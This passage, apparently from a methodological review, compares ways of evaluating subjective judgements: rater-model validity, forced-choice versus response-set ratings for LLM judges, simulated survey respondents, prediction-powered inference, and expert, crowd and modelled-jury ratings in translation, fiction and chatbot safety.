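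**Predictive validity** is how well the score predicts outcomes outside the rating task. If the score measures personal offence, it should help predict which comments women over 60 report, hide or complain about. Predicting more ratings, even for new comments, doesn't count. The developer needs records of behaviour that were not used to build the score, but the main tests of jury learning, DEM-MoE and demographic prompting used only ratings. Hypothesis validity is similar, but concerns whether the scores support what researchers already know about the construct. For instance, predicted scores for non-Black raters should reproduce their tendency to rate African American English as more toxic.

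**Consequential validity** concerns the effects of acting on a score, which can be harmful even when the score is accurate. If a forum hides every comment that scores above 0.5, it may hide older women's own accounts of abuse. Writers may learn to phrase insults politely enough to score below 0.5, and the company may stop asking older women what they think. Evidence of these effects would come from appeals, a review of hidden comments and interviews with the people affected. Gordon and colleagues showed that juries chosen by moderators would change many decisions, but did not show how those changes would affect a community.

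Validity also depends on where the developer uses the score. Wallach and colleagues say developers must recheck validity in each new context. Good results on American social media comments would not justify using the same score for messages between colleagues in India.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Even a well-chosen panel's ratings can mislead if the question allows only one answer. A rater may think a sarcastic comment could fairly count as either offensive or harmless. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They distinguish a forced choice, where the rater must pick one option, from a response set, where the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable. A yes-or-no question has two possible forced choices but three possible response sets: yes, no, or both.

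They describe how the record becomes distorted with the equation

O = F(Eθ)

where θ holds the share of raters with each response set and O the share who pick each option when forced. The matrix E represents slips, such as overlooking an option, and F represents how raters choose one option from a set. Many different values of θ can produce the same O. Suppose 30% of raters call a comment offensive when they must choose. If the other 70% find only "not offensive" reasonable, the share who consider "offensive" a reasonable answer is also 30%. If three in ten of the others would accept either answer, the share is 30% + 0.3 × 70%, or 51%.

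This can make a bad judge look good. In the invented example below, people choose "not offensive" whenever both answers seem reasonable, while the first model chooses "offensive". The models' percentages come from repeated runs.

| | Only "offensive" is reasonable | Only "not offensive" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choice of "offensive" | Response set includes "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
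| People | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| First model | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Second model | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The first model interprets the comment exactly as people do and differs only in what it does when in doubt, while the second misses the ambiguity. Yet on forced choices, the second model appears to match people perfectly and the first appears to be 40 percentage points off.

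Forced choice can also create false differences between groups. Women over 60 and men under 30 might find the same comments borderline, but one group might tend to tick "offensive" when in doubt and the other "not offensive". A model trained on their answers would wrongly predict that the comments offend one group more than the other.

Response sets lose information too, because they don't show which way an undecided rater leans. A team that needs to know this should ask both questions.

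### Two practical checks

Guerdan and colleagues recommend judging a model partly by what happens when a team uses it. Both their checks start by turning ratings into yes-or-no decisions. An item counts as toxic if the share of response sets that include "toxic" is at least τ, a threshold the team sets as a matter of policy.

The filtering check tests whether the model and people would remove the same items. Its measure, decision consistency, is the share of items on which they make the same decision. The prevalence check tests whether the model gets the overall amount of toxicity right, by subtracting the share of items that people would count as toxic from the share that the model would.

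Suppose people would count 20 of a chatbot's 100 replies as toxic.

| | Replies counted as toxic | Of these, also toxic according to people | Decision consistency | Prevalence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 20 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| Judge Y | 10 | 10 | 90% | −10 percentage points |

Judge X is better for reporting how often the chatbot is toxic, because its ten misses and ten false alarms cancel out, but Judge Y is better for filtering because it makes only ten mistakes. A developer who knew only one of these figures could choose the wrong judge.

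### How much worse the chosen judge can be

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. They picked the best judge by each of several agreement measures, then checked how well it performed at filtering and prevalence estimation. Judges selected by standard validation with forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

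An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reports that the models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When a model judged the fluency of a summary and picked the negative answer, the estimated probability that its response set also included the positive answer ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. On the same task, one version of KL divergence ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest prevalence error, which is the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased that error by 0.28. These models are old, but newer ones could also differ from people in how they resolve doubt.

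The 31% is the worst case, and it depends on assuming that people would accept a second answer about as often as the models did. Guerdan and colleagues used this assumption to simulate people's response sets, because the datasets contained only people's forced choices. The experiment therefore shows only how much harm forced choice could do. It also favoured the response-set measure, because the two practical checks use response sets too.

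Still, some of the wrong rankings appeared even when the researchers assumed that people's forced choices and response sets were identical, because the models' forced choices differed from their response sets. The raters Chew and colleagues studied also seemed willing to accept more than one answer.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, developers can collect response sets. If they already have a large set of forced choices, they can collect both a forced choice and a response set for a small sample of items and use these to estimate F. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete response sets. This method assumes that all raters resolve doubt in the same way, which seems unlikely if some are much stricter than others.

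### Scoring a simulation against people's own second answers

When a model simulates a particular person, the person's own consistency provides a baseline. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used this baseline with 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer asked each person about their life and opinions for about two hours. The participants also answered a personality questionnaire and questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the questionnaires, games and experiments.

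The researchers then gave a language model information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. They left out survey questions that overlapped with this information. In the current version of the study, the model is Claude Opus 5.5, except in the fine-tuned condition. The table shows accuracy on 150 survey questions. The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures, and the final one shows how much of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency each method closes.

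| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by people's consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned open-weight model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
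| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by people's consistency is reasonable, since a model can hardly be expected to predict passing changes of mind. But the resulting score can make a model seem more accurate than it is. The original version of the study became known for the figure of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is a share of people's own consistency, not the share of answers the simulations got right. In the current version, giving everybody the most common answer scores 75% on this measure. Demographic information adds almost nothing to that score, while an interview closes half of the remaining gap.

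A model's agreement with people can also exceed people's consistency with themselves, because the model need not add errors of its own. Park and colleagues account for this on questions with ordered answers by correcting the correlation for noise in both the people's and the simulations' answers. With interviews and survey answers combined, the correction raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure should be compared with 1, not with the correlation of 0.76 between people's two rounds of answers.

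The results also depended on what the model was predicting. The combined information raised the correlation for personality traits from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86, close to the retest figure of 0.95. It didn't help with the economic games, where the average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 for demographics and 0.21 for people's own second choices. A simulation that predicts stated attitudes well may therefore fail to predict what people do. No one in the study rated comments, so a developer who wants simulated raters of offensiveness would have to run a similar test with comments.

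### What accuracy for individuals leaves out

Park and colleagues also measured eight ways in which simulated samples can differ from real ones. Earlier research had found, for example, that simulated people differ from one another too little, that their attitudes follow ideology too closely and that experiments affect them too strongly. Compared with using demographics alone, adding interviews and survey answers closed 57% of the gap in variance, 60% of the gap in ideological sorting and 46% of the gap in the size of experimental effects. The median across all eight measures was 53.5%. The simulations still chose the most profitable option in the economic games more often than people did. The researchers did not preregister the eight measures or the condition that combined interviews with survey answers, so these results deserve a little more caution than the comparison between interviews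 and demographics.

If the members of a simulated jury differ too little and follow political lines too closely, the jury will understate disagreement within each political group and exaggerate the divide between groups, though its average verdict could still be right.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a system that used no interviews or individual training records. It predicted the correct direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of 400 test cases, compared with 82.9% and 80.9% for two other systems. An answer that did not differ between groups counted as half right, so a model that ignored the groups would have scored 50%. The test cases came from families of surveys that the system had seen in training. On new questions, its predicted distributions were less accurate than those of the other two systems. About 4.7% of its answers would have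 had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% of theirs.

Getting the direction of a group difference right is useful but not enough to show that a group score is valid. A model can still exaggerate the difference, as Occhipinti and colleagues found with the profile for Black raters.

### Correcting a model's average with a few human ratings

A developer who knows that a model is biased can still use it to estimate an average. Prediction-powered inference combines model scores for many items with human ratings for a small random sample of them. The sample shows how far the model is off on average, and the developer adds this difference to the model's overall mean:

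corrected mean = model mean on all items + (human mean on the sample − model mean on the sample)

Suppose a model scores 10,000 comments for offensiveness, with a mean of 0.30. People also rate 400 of the comments. On those 400, the model's mean is 0.32 and the human mean is 0.38, so the model scores 0.06 too low on average. The corrected mean for all 10,000 comments is 0.30 + 0.06, or 0.36.

The model's scores suggest that the 400 comments are slightly more offensive than the full set (0.32 compared with 0.30), so the method lowers the human mean by 0.02, from 0.38 to 0.36.

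The model helps more when its scores closely follow people's ratings from comment to comment. Suppose each of the 400 comments has one human rating, either 0 or 1. The human mean alone would have a standard error of about 0.024. If the differences between the human ratings and the model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the corrected mean has a standard error of about 0.020, which is about as precise as 580 human ratings without a model. A model that gave every comment 0.30 would add nothing, because the corrected mean would equal the human mean of 0.38. If the scores varied with no relation to people's ratings, the corrected mean would be less precise than the human mean alone, unless the developer reduced the model's weight.

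The 400 comments must be a random sample. If the team asked people to rate only the most contested comments, the model's error on those might be very different from its error on the rest. The method corrects only the average. A comment that the model wrongly scored 0.1 keeps that score, so the correction helps with estimating prevalence but not with deciding which comments to remove.

More importantly, the method corrects the model only towards the people who were asked. Suppose 40 of the 400 ratings came from women over 60 and averaged 0.65, while the other 360 averaged 0.35, which together give the human mean of 0.38. The corrected mean of 0.36 estimates the view of a panel in which women over 60 supply a tenth of the ratings. To estimate these women's own view, the developer would have to apply the correction using only their ratings, and the mean of 40 ratings has a standard error of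 about 0.075. Recruiting more women over 60 would reduce that uncertainty, but having the same mix of people rate more comments would mainly make the estimate of that group's average opinion more precise.

Guerdan and colleagues add that the correction relies on human ratings that may be misleading. If raters ticked "not offensive" whenever they were unsure, or missed coded insults, the corrected mean will include those errors.

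## Experts, averaged crowds and modelled groups compared

One evaluation method can be better than another by some criteria and worse by others. It may match the judgement of trained people more closely, predict users' reactions more accurately, rank competing systems more consistently when repeated, or represent all groups of users more equally.

In an experiment by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, experts and lay readers compared fiction excerpts by human writers with excerpts by AI models that worked from instructions and examples. A program that always picked the human excerpt as the better written would have matched the experts' majority on 82.7% of the comparisons and the lay readers' majority on 44.0%. It would also be perfectly repeatable, since its answer never changes. A publisher who wants to predict a trained editor's judgement might find the program useful, but one who wants to predict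 the public's choice would do better by choosing at random.

### Translation by crowds and by professionals

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which people score the output of many translation systems. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had people rescore some of the translations from the 2020 competition. These covered 1,418 short passages, called segments, translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each language pair had translations from ten sources, two or three of them human.

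Using a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), six professional translators per language pair marked up to five errors in each segment. A major error carried a penalty of 5 points, most minor errors 1, and a segment too garbled to analyse 25. Separate groups of professionals and crowdworkers instead gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6. Because these two groups used the same scale, comparing them isolates the effect of expertise better than comparing either with the original WMT scores.

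The table shows how often each method ranked two sources in the same order as the professionals' error marking did, based on each source's average score. Random ordering would give about 50%.

| Method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT scores | 64% | 50% |
| Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | 91% | 60% |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 98% | 98% |

Professionals who gave a single score ranked the sources almost exactly as other professionals did by marking errors. Crowdworkers came close to that ranking on German but not on Chinese, where the machine systems were more alike in quality. Even on German, the crowd's average scores for the best and worst sources differed by only 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals.

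The original WMT scores did worst, partly because of how WMT collected them. For German, WMT used researchers and translators, who did worse than the crowdworkers who rated on the 0 to 6 scale. But they supplied fewer than one usable rating for every two segments, and they rated different documents for different systems. For Chinese, WMT's crowdworkers compared each translation with a human translation in English instead of with the Chinese original.

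Raters disagreed about one set of German translations, which linguists had produced by rewording an existing human translation as much as they could. Professionals ranked it third of ten, ahead of every machine, while crowdworkers ranked it fifth and WMT's raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) also found that crowdworkers marked down German-to-English human translations that strayed from the reference. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites a study of 11 languages in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little. Hiring more crowdworkers would not remove a shared preference for literal translations.

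### Accuracy and fluency

In 2020, professionals ranked every human translation above the output of every machine translation system. More recent results are less clear-cut, partly because systems have improved and partly because a translation can be accurate without reading well.

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of raters using 497 English segments from WMT's 2024 test. Each segment had eight Russian translations, one of them by a human. The raters were WMT's own annotators, in-house evaluators who were native Russian speakers with advanced English, and 13 professional translators chosen through tests and interviews.

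| Raters | Median time per translation | Errors marked per translation | Rank of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 3rd of 8 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 3rd of 8 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1st of 8 |

The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators found, while WMT's annotators marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals found. This suggests that WMT's annotators missed errors rather than looked for different things. The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators using nearly the same procedure, so most of the increase probably came from who they were and how long they took. The professionals used a new procedure with more categories and severity levels, so their lead over the in-house evaluators can't be attributed to expertise alone. Most of the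 researchers work at Yandex, whose system was in the comparison, but the professionals ranked it fifth, as WMT's annotators had.

The professionals also scored accuracy and fluency separately, from 0 to 100.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 |
| Dubformer's system | 83.65 | 84.08 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 |

The human translation came first on fluency and third on accuracy. Its first place overall depends on giving the two qualities equal weight, and even then it leads Dubformer's system by less than 0.1 points. If accuracy has weight w and fluency has weight 1 − w, the two are level when

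80.81w + 87.08(1 − w) = 83.65w + 84.08(1 − w)

which gives a w of about 0.51. With any greater weight on accuracy, the machine wins. The professionals supplied careful scores for each quality, but someone still has to decide how much each one matters. A hospital translating dosage instructions and a publisher translating a novel would have good reasons to decide differently.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group, whose members were statistically indistinguishable, for only six of 15 language pairs. Raters for most of those pairs marked errors and then gave an overall score. Literary texts received the highest scores. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may be because marking errors favours translations without technical faults, even if they lose the author's voice. Even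 skilled raters may miss a quality that the procedure doesn't cover.

### Trained and general readers of fiction

Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked how well written an excerpt was and how faithfully it matched the style of the author it imitated. The table shows how often the majority in each group preferred the human excerpt. The second row is calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| AI excerpt came from | Quality, experts | Quality, lay readers | Style, experts | Style, lay readers |
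|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model given instructions and examples | 82.7% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| A model fine-tuned on the author's books | 37.8% | 31.1% | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Replacing experts with lay readers would have changed the conclusion about writing quality for the first kind of model but not for the second. The remaining gap in quality, 6.7 percentage points, is six of 90 comparisons, too few to show that the groups still differ. The two rows also cover different numbers of comparisons, so some of the change may come from the excerpts. But the shift among experts is large, so a crowd that was a poor substitute for experts on one model might be adequate on the next, and a developer would have to check again for each new model.

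The larger study by Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how much readers agreed within each group. On writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among readers from graduate writing programmes and 0.08 among general readers. On style, the figures were 0.58 and 0.10. The researchers had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes vary.

An average becomes more repeatable as more readers contribute to it. If κ is roughly the reliability of a single reader, the reliability of an average of n readers is

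nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ)

For writing quality, the average rating of eight general readers has a reliability of 0.64 / 1.56, or 0.41, the same as one trained reader. Matching a panel of three trained readers would take about 24 general readers. A large enough crowd can therefore be as repeatable as a few experts, and may still be cheaper, but its average would estimate general taste rather than what a trained reader thinks.

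Averaging general readers' judgements may also hide several kinds of taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models individual readers' preferences from measurable features of stories, and finds two main types of reader that correspond closely to expertise. The type made up largely of lay readers favoured accessible text with a rich vocabulary. This is close to a rater model for fiction, and a developer could build a jury from such types. The paper also reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, ordinary readers preferred AI text to work by celebrated writers, and in another, literary experts preferred a professional's work to a model's. Those studies used different writers and models as well as different readers, so they are weaker evidence about expertise than experiments in which experts and lay readers read the same excerpts.

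### Chatbot safety

Experts have an advantage over other raters in judging a chatbot's reply when its safety depends on knowledge or a written policy, but not when it depends on how people will take the reply, because experts' own reactions are those of only one group of readers.

Researchers can compare the safety experts' labels in DICES with the ratings of its diverse crowd, but how often the two match depends partly on whom the researchers recruited. In the conversation about "the lynching tree", most of the Black raters but only about a third of the White raters called the reply unsafe. Together, 25 of the 48 did, a majority that would disappear if the pool had included slightly fewer Black raters. An expert who labelled the conversation unsafe would then no longer match the majority.

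No single label can represent both groups. If a company wants to know how many Black users would object, the ratings from the 23 Black raters are more direct evidence than an expert's label. Of those raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points because the group is so small. If the company wants to know whether the chatbot broke a rule about references to racial violence, the expert's label is the better target, and the split between groups is a reason to reconsider the rule.

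In DICES, a "yes" to any question counted as "unsafe", so experts and the crowd could give the same overall label while objecting to different things. Comparing their answers on misinformation and offence separately would show where expertise matters.

### How far experts disagree

Experts often disagree with one another, and even with themselves. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations from nine machine systems and one human source. Two sets of translators scored every translation from 0 to 100, and some translations appeared twice to check each person's consistency.

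Two professionals' scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, depending on how many translations they saw on screen. When one professional scored the same translation twice, the scores differed by 8 to 14 points. With three translations on screen, professionals' scores differed by 17.0 points on average, almost as much as the 18.7 points between the average scores of the best and worst sources.

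Experts can still rank systems fairly well, because much of this disagreement cancels out over many segments. When Zouhar and colleagues ranked systems using random subsets of their data, the rankings had an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking from the full data. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reaching 0.9 would take 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. A developer who needs a verdict on one passage can't rely on this averaging and would need several experts to judge it.

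How the items are presented to experts also matters. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, the human translation ranked fifth when translators saw one version at a time and third when they saw three or four together. The scores were close, so chance may explain some of the change, but a claim that machines translate better than people should not rest on a ranking this sensitive to how many versions are shown at once.

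In WMT's 2025 results, the correlation between raters' scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese, even though the Japanese and Chinese panels consisted of professional translators or linguists with experience of this work. If most of the translations were good, their quality would have varied little, which would lower the correlation. High agreement doesn't prove that raters were careful either. The two raters for Ukrainian had a correlation of 0.64 but spent only 0.3 seconds per source word. Reading the source and the translation once each, at a typical 240 words a minute, would take about 0.5 seconds per source word. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither speed nor the number of errors marked predicted agreement.

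People also disagree about where the errors in a translation are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the passages marked in different rounds of human annotation overlapped with an F1 of at most 0.51. Gordon and colleagues note that in other tasks, such as detecting toxicity or misinformation and diagnosing disease, up to a third of experts disagree with each other about an average item.

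### What training can remove

Trained raters may agree because they have learned to notice the same errors or because they have learned the same conventions. Some scoring rules explicitly exclude opinions. The version of MQM that Freitag and colleagues used has a "neutral" category for purely subjective objections, which don't affect the score. Popov and colleagues' lowest severity level covers debatable points of style that some translators wouldn't call mistakes. Popov and colleagues count these points in their own score but exclude them when converting it to MQM.

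The rule makes little difference in the Russian data, because only 0.33 of the 4.66 points the professionals marked per translation were of this kind. In a test of prose style, where raters differ mostly over taste, it could discard most of their judgements.

Differences in strictness are harder to handle. Among the six translators who marked errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, the strictest gave 79% more error points than the most lenient (6.27 compared with 3.50 per segment). The machine systems' averages ranged only from 5.03 to 5.85. If each translator had judged a different system, the ranking would have reflected the translators more than the systems. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each translator judge all ten translations of the same documents. They also suggest that a statistical model of the raters could correct for such differences.

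Correcting for strictness loses little when the aim is to rank systems, but it can do harm when the aim is to decide whether a translation is good enough to publish, because the strict translator may be right. Raters also differed in what they objected to. One of the German translators used the awkward-style category much more than the others, while another barely used it. Training could teach both to apply the category in the same way, but it might also persuade the first to stop reporting a problem that spoils the text for many readers.

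Similarly, trained fiction readers may agree because they perceive more than other people, or because they share a taste acquired on similar courses. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning made AI text more appealing to experts by removing the clichés, awkward phrasing and overly ornate language they had used to recognise it. If so, part of their earlier agreement came from knowing the same list of faults. Those faults may be real, but a text without them can still be dull.

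A team could test what its training does by asking raters, before and after it, for both their own opinion and the label that the guidelines require. If only the labels converge, the raters have learned the policy and kept their views, and the team can store both answers. If their opinions converge as well, the team should ask for reasons. Raters who can now point to a specific error, such as a mistranslated word, have learned to see it, while those who can only cite the guidelines may just have adopted the trainer's taste.

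### Modelled juries beside experts

The tests of jury learning, DEM-MoE and demographic prompting measure how well a model reproduces its raters' judgements, but not whether it would match experts on the same items. None covers writing quality or the helpfulness of chatbot replies, so they are weak evidence for replacing experts with such models when judging either.

A jury also reproduces its members' weaknesses as judges. If crowdworkers prefer literal translations, a jury of modelled crowdworkers will probably prefer them too, whatever its mix of age, race or gender. A developer who wants trained judgement would need to include modelled experts. The translators in the study by Freitag and colleagues would be good candidates, because each judged about 7,000 segments translated into German or 10,000 translated into English, compared with about 31 comments per rater in the toxicity data.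 But the study had only six translators per language pair, and a model trained on translation errors from 2020 might miss the subtler errors that current systems make.

To compare the approaches directly, researchers would need experts and a large sample of users to judge the same new items. They could then score a modelled jury and a simulated group against the experts and again against the users, with a held-out person as the baseline each time. The jury might well predict users better than a single expert does, but predict other experts less well. Amin and colleagues found that one model estimate can be worth several raters, but this applies only to the test against users, since their target was the share of a group that would call a comment toxic.

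Automatic judges in translation show what can go wrong without such checks. WMT's 2025 organisers combined several automatic scores, some of them from language models, into a provisional ranking. One system came first for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower. Some competitors had trained their systems with one of the scoring methods, which can raise a score without improving the translation. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a task of translating into Kazakh in which three automatic metrics all gave their best score to a candidate in fluent Russian. A person who reads Kazakh would have rejected it at once, but using three metrics did not prevent the error because all three had the same weakness.

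### Costs and uses of the four approaches

Expert judgement is expensive mainly because it takes time. Popov and colleagues' professionals earned twice the hourly pay of the in-house evaluators and took about 2.6 times as long, so each translation cost roughly five times as much to judge. Zouhar and colleagues cut professionals' average time per segment by 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, by showing them three translations at once instead of one, and the professionals agreed with each other slightly more. WMT (2026) announced plans to show translations side by side in its 2026 evaluation.

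Most of the cost of a modelled jury comes at the start, when the developer must collect many ratings and record who gave each one. The developer can then use the model to judge new items, or change the jury's makeup, without paying for more ratings. A simulated group costs even less to set up. Both methods still need some new human ratings as a check, and a cost estimate that leaves these out will be too low.

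| | Expert | Averaged crowd | Modelled jury | Simulated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Trained judgement, or whether an item meets a written standard | The average view of the people hired | The average view of raters chosen by stated rules | A language model's estimate of a group's view |
| Data needed | Judgements from several experts, each covering all the systems compared | Many ratings per item, from people who resemble the users | Past ratings linked to individual raters, with enough from each group | A description of the group, plus some real ratings to test the prompt |
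| Cost | High for every item | Low per rating, but high in total if opinions are divided | High at first, then low per item | Lowest, apart from the checks |
| Typical failure | One person's taste or strictness becomes the standard | Outvotes minorities and misses subtle errors | Repeats its raters' blind spots and predicts small groups badly | Stereotypes the group, or makes the same error on every item |
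| Suitable use | Accuracy of translations or medical advice, craft in writing, breaches of policy | How general readers or users will react | Large numbers of similar decisions where people dispute who should judge | A first estimate for a large, well-documented group, or choosing where to collect real ratings |
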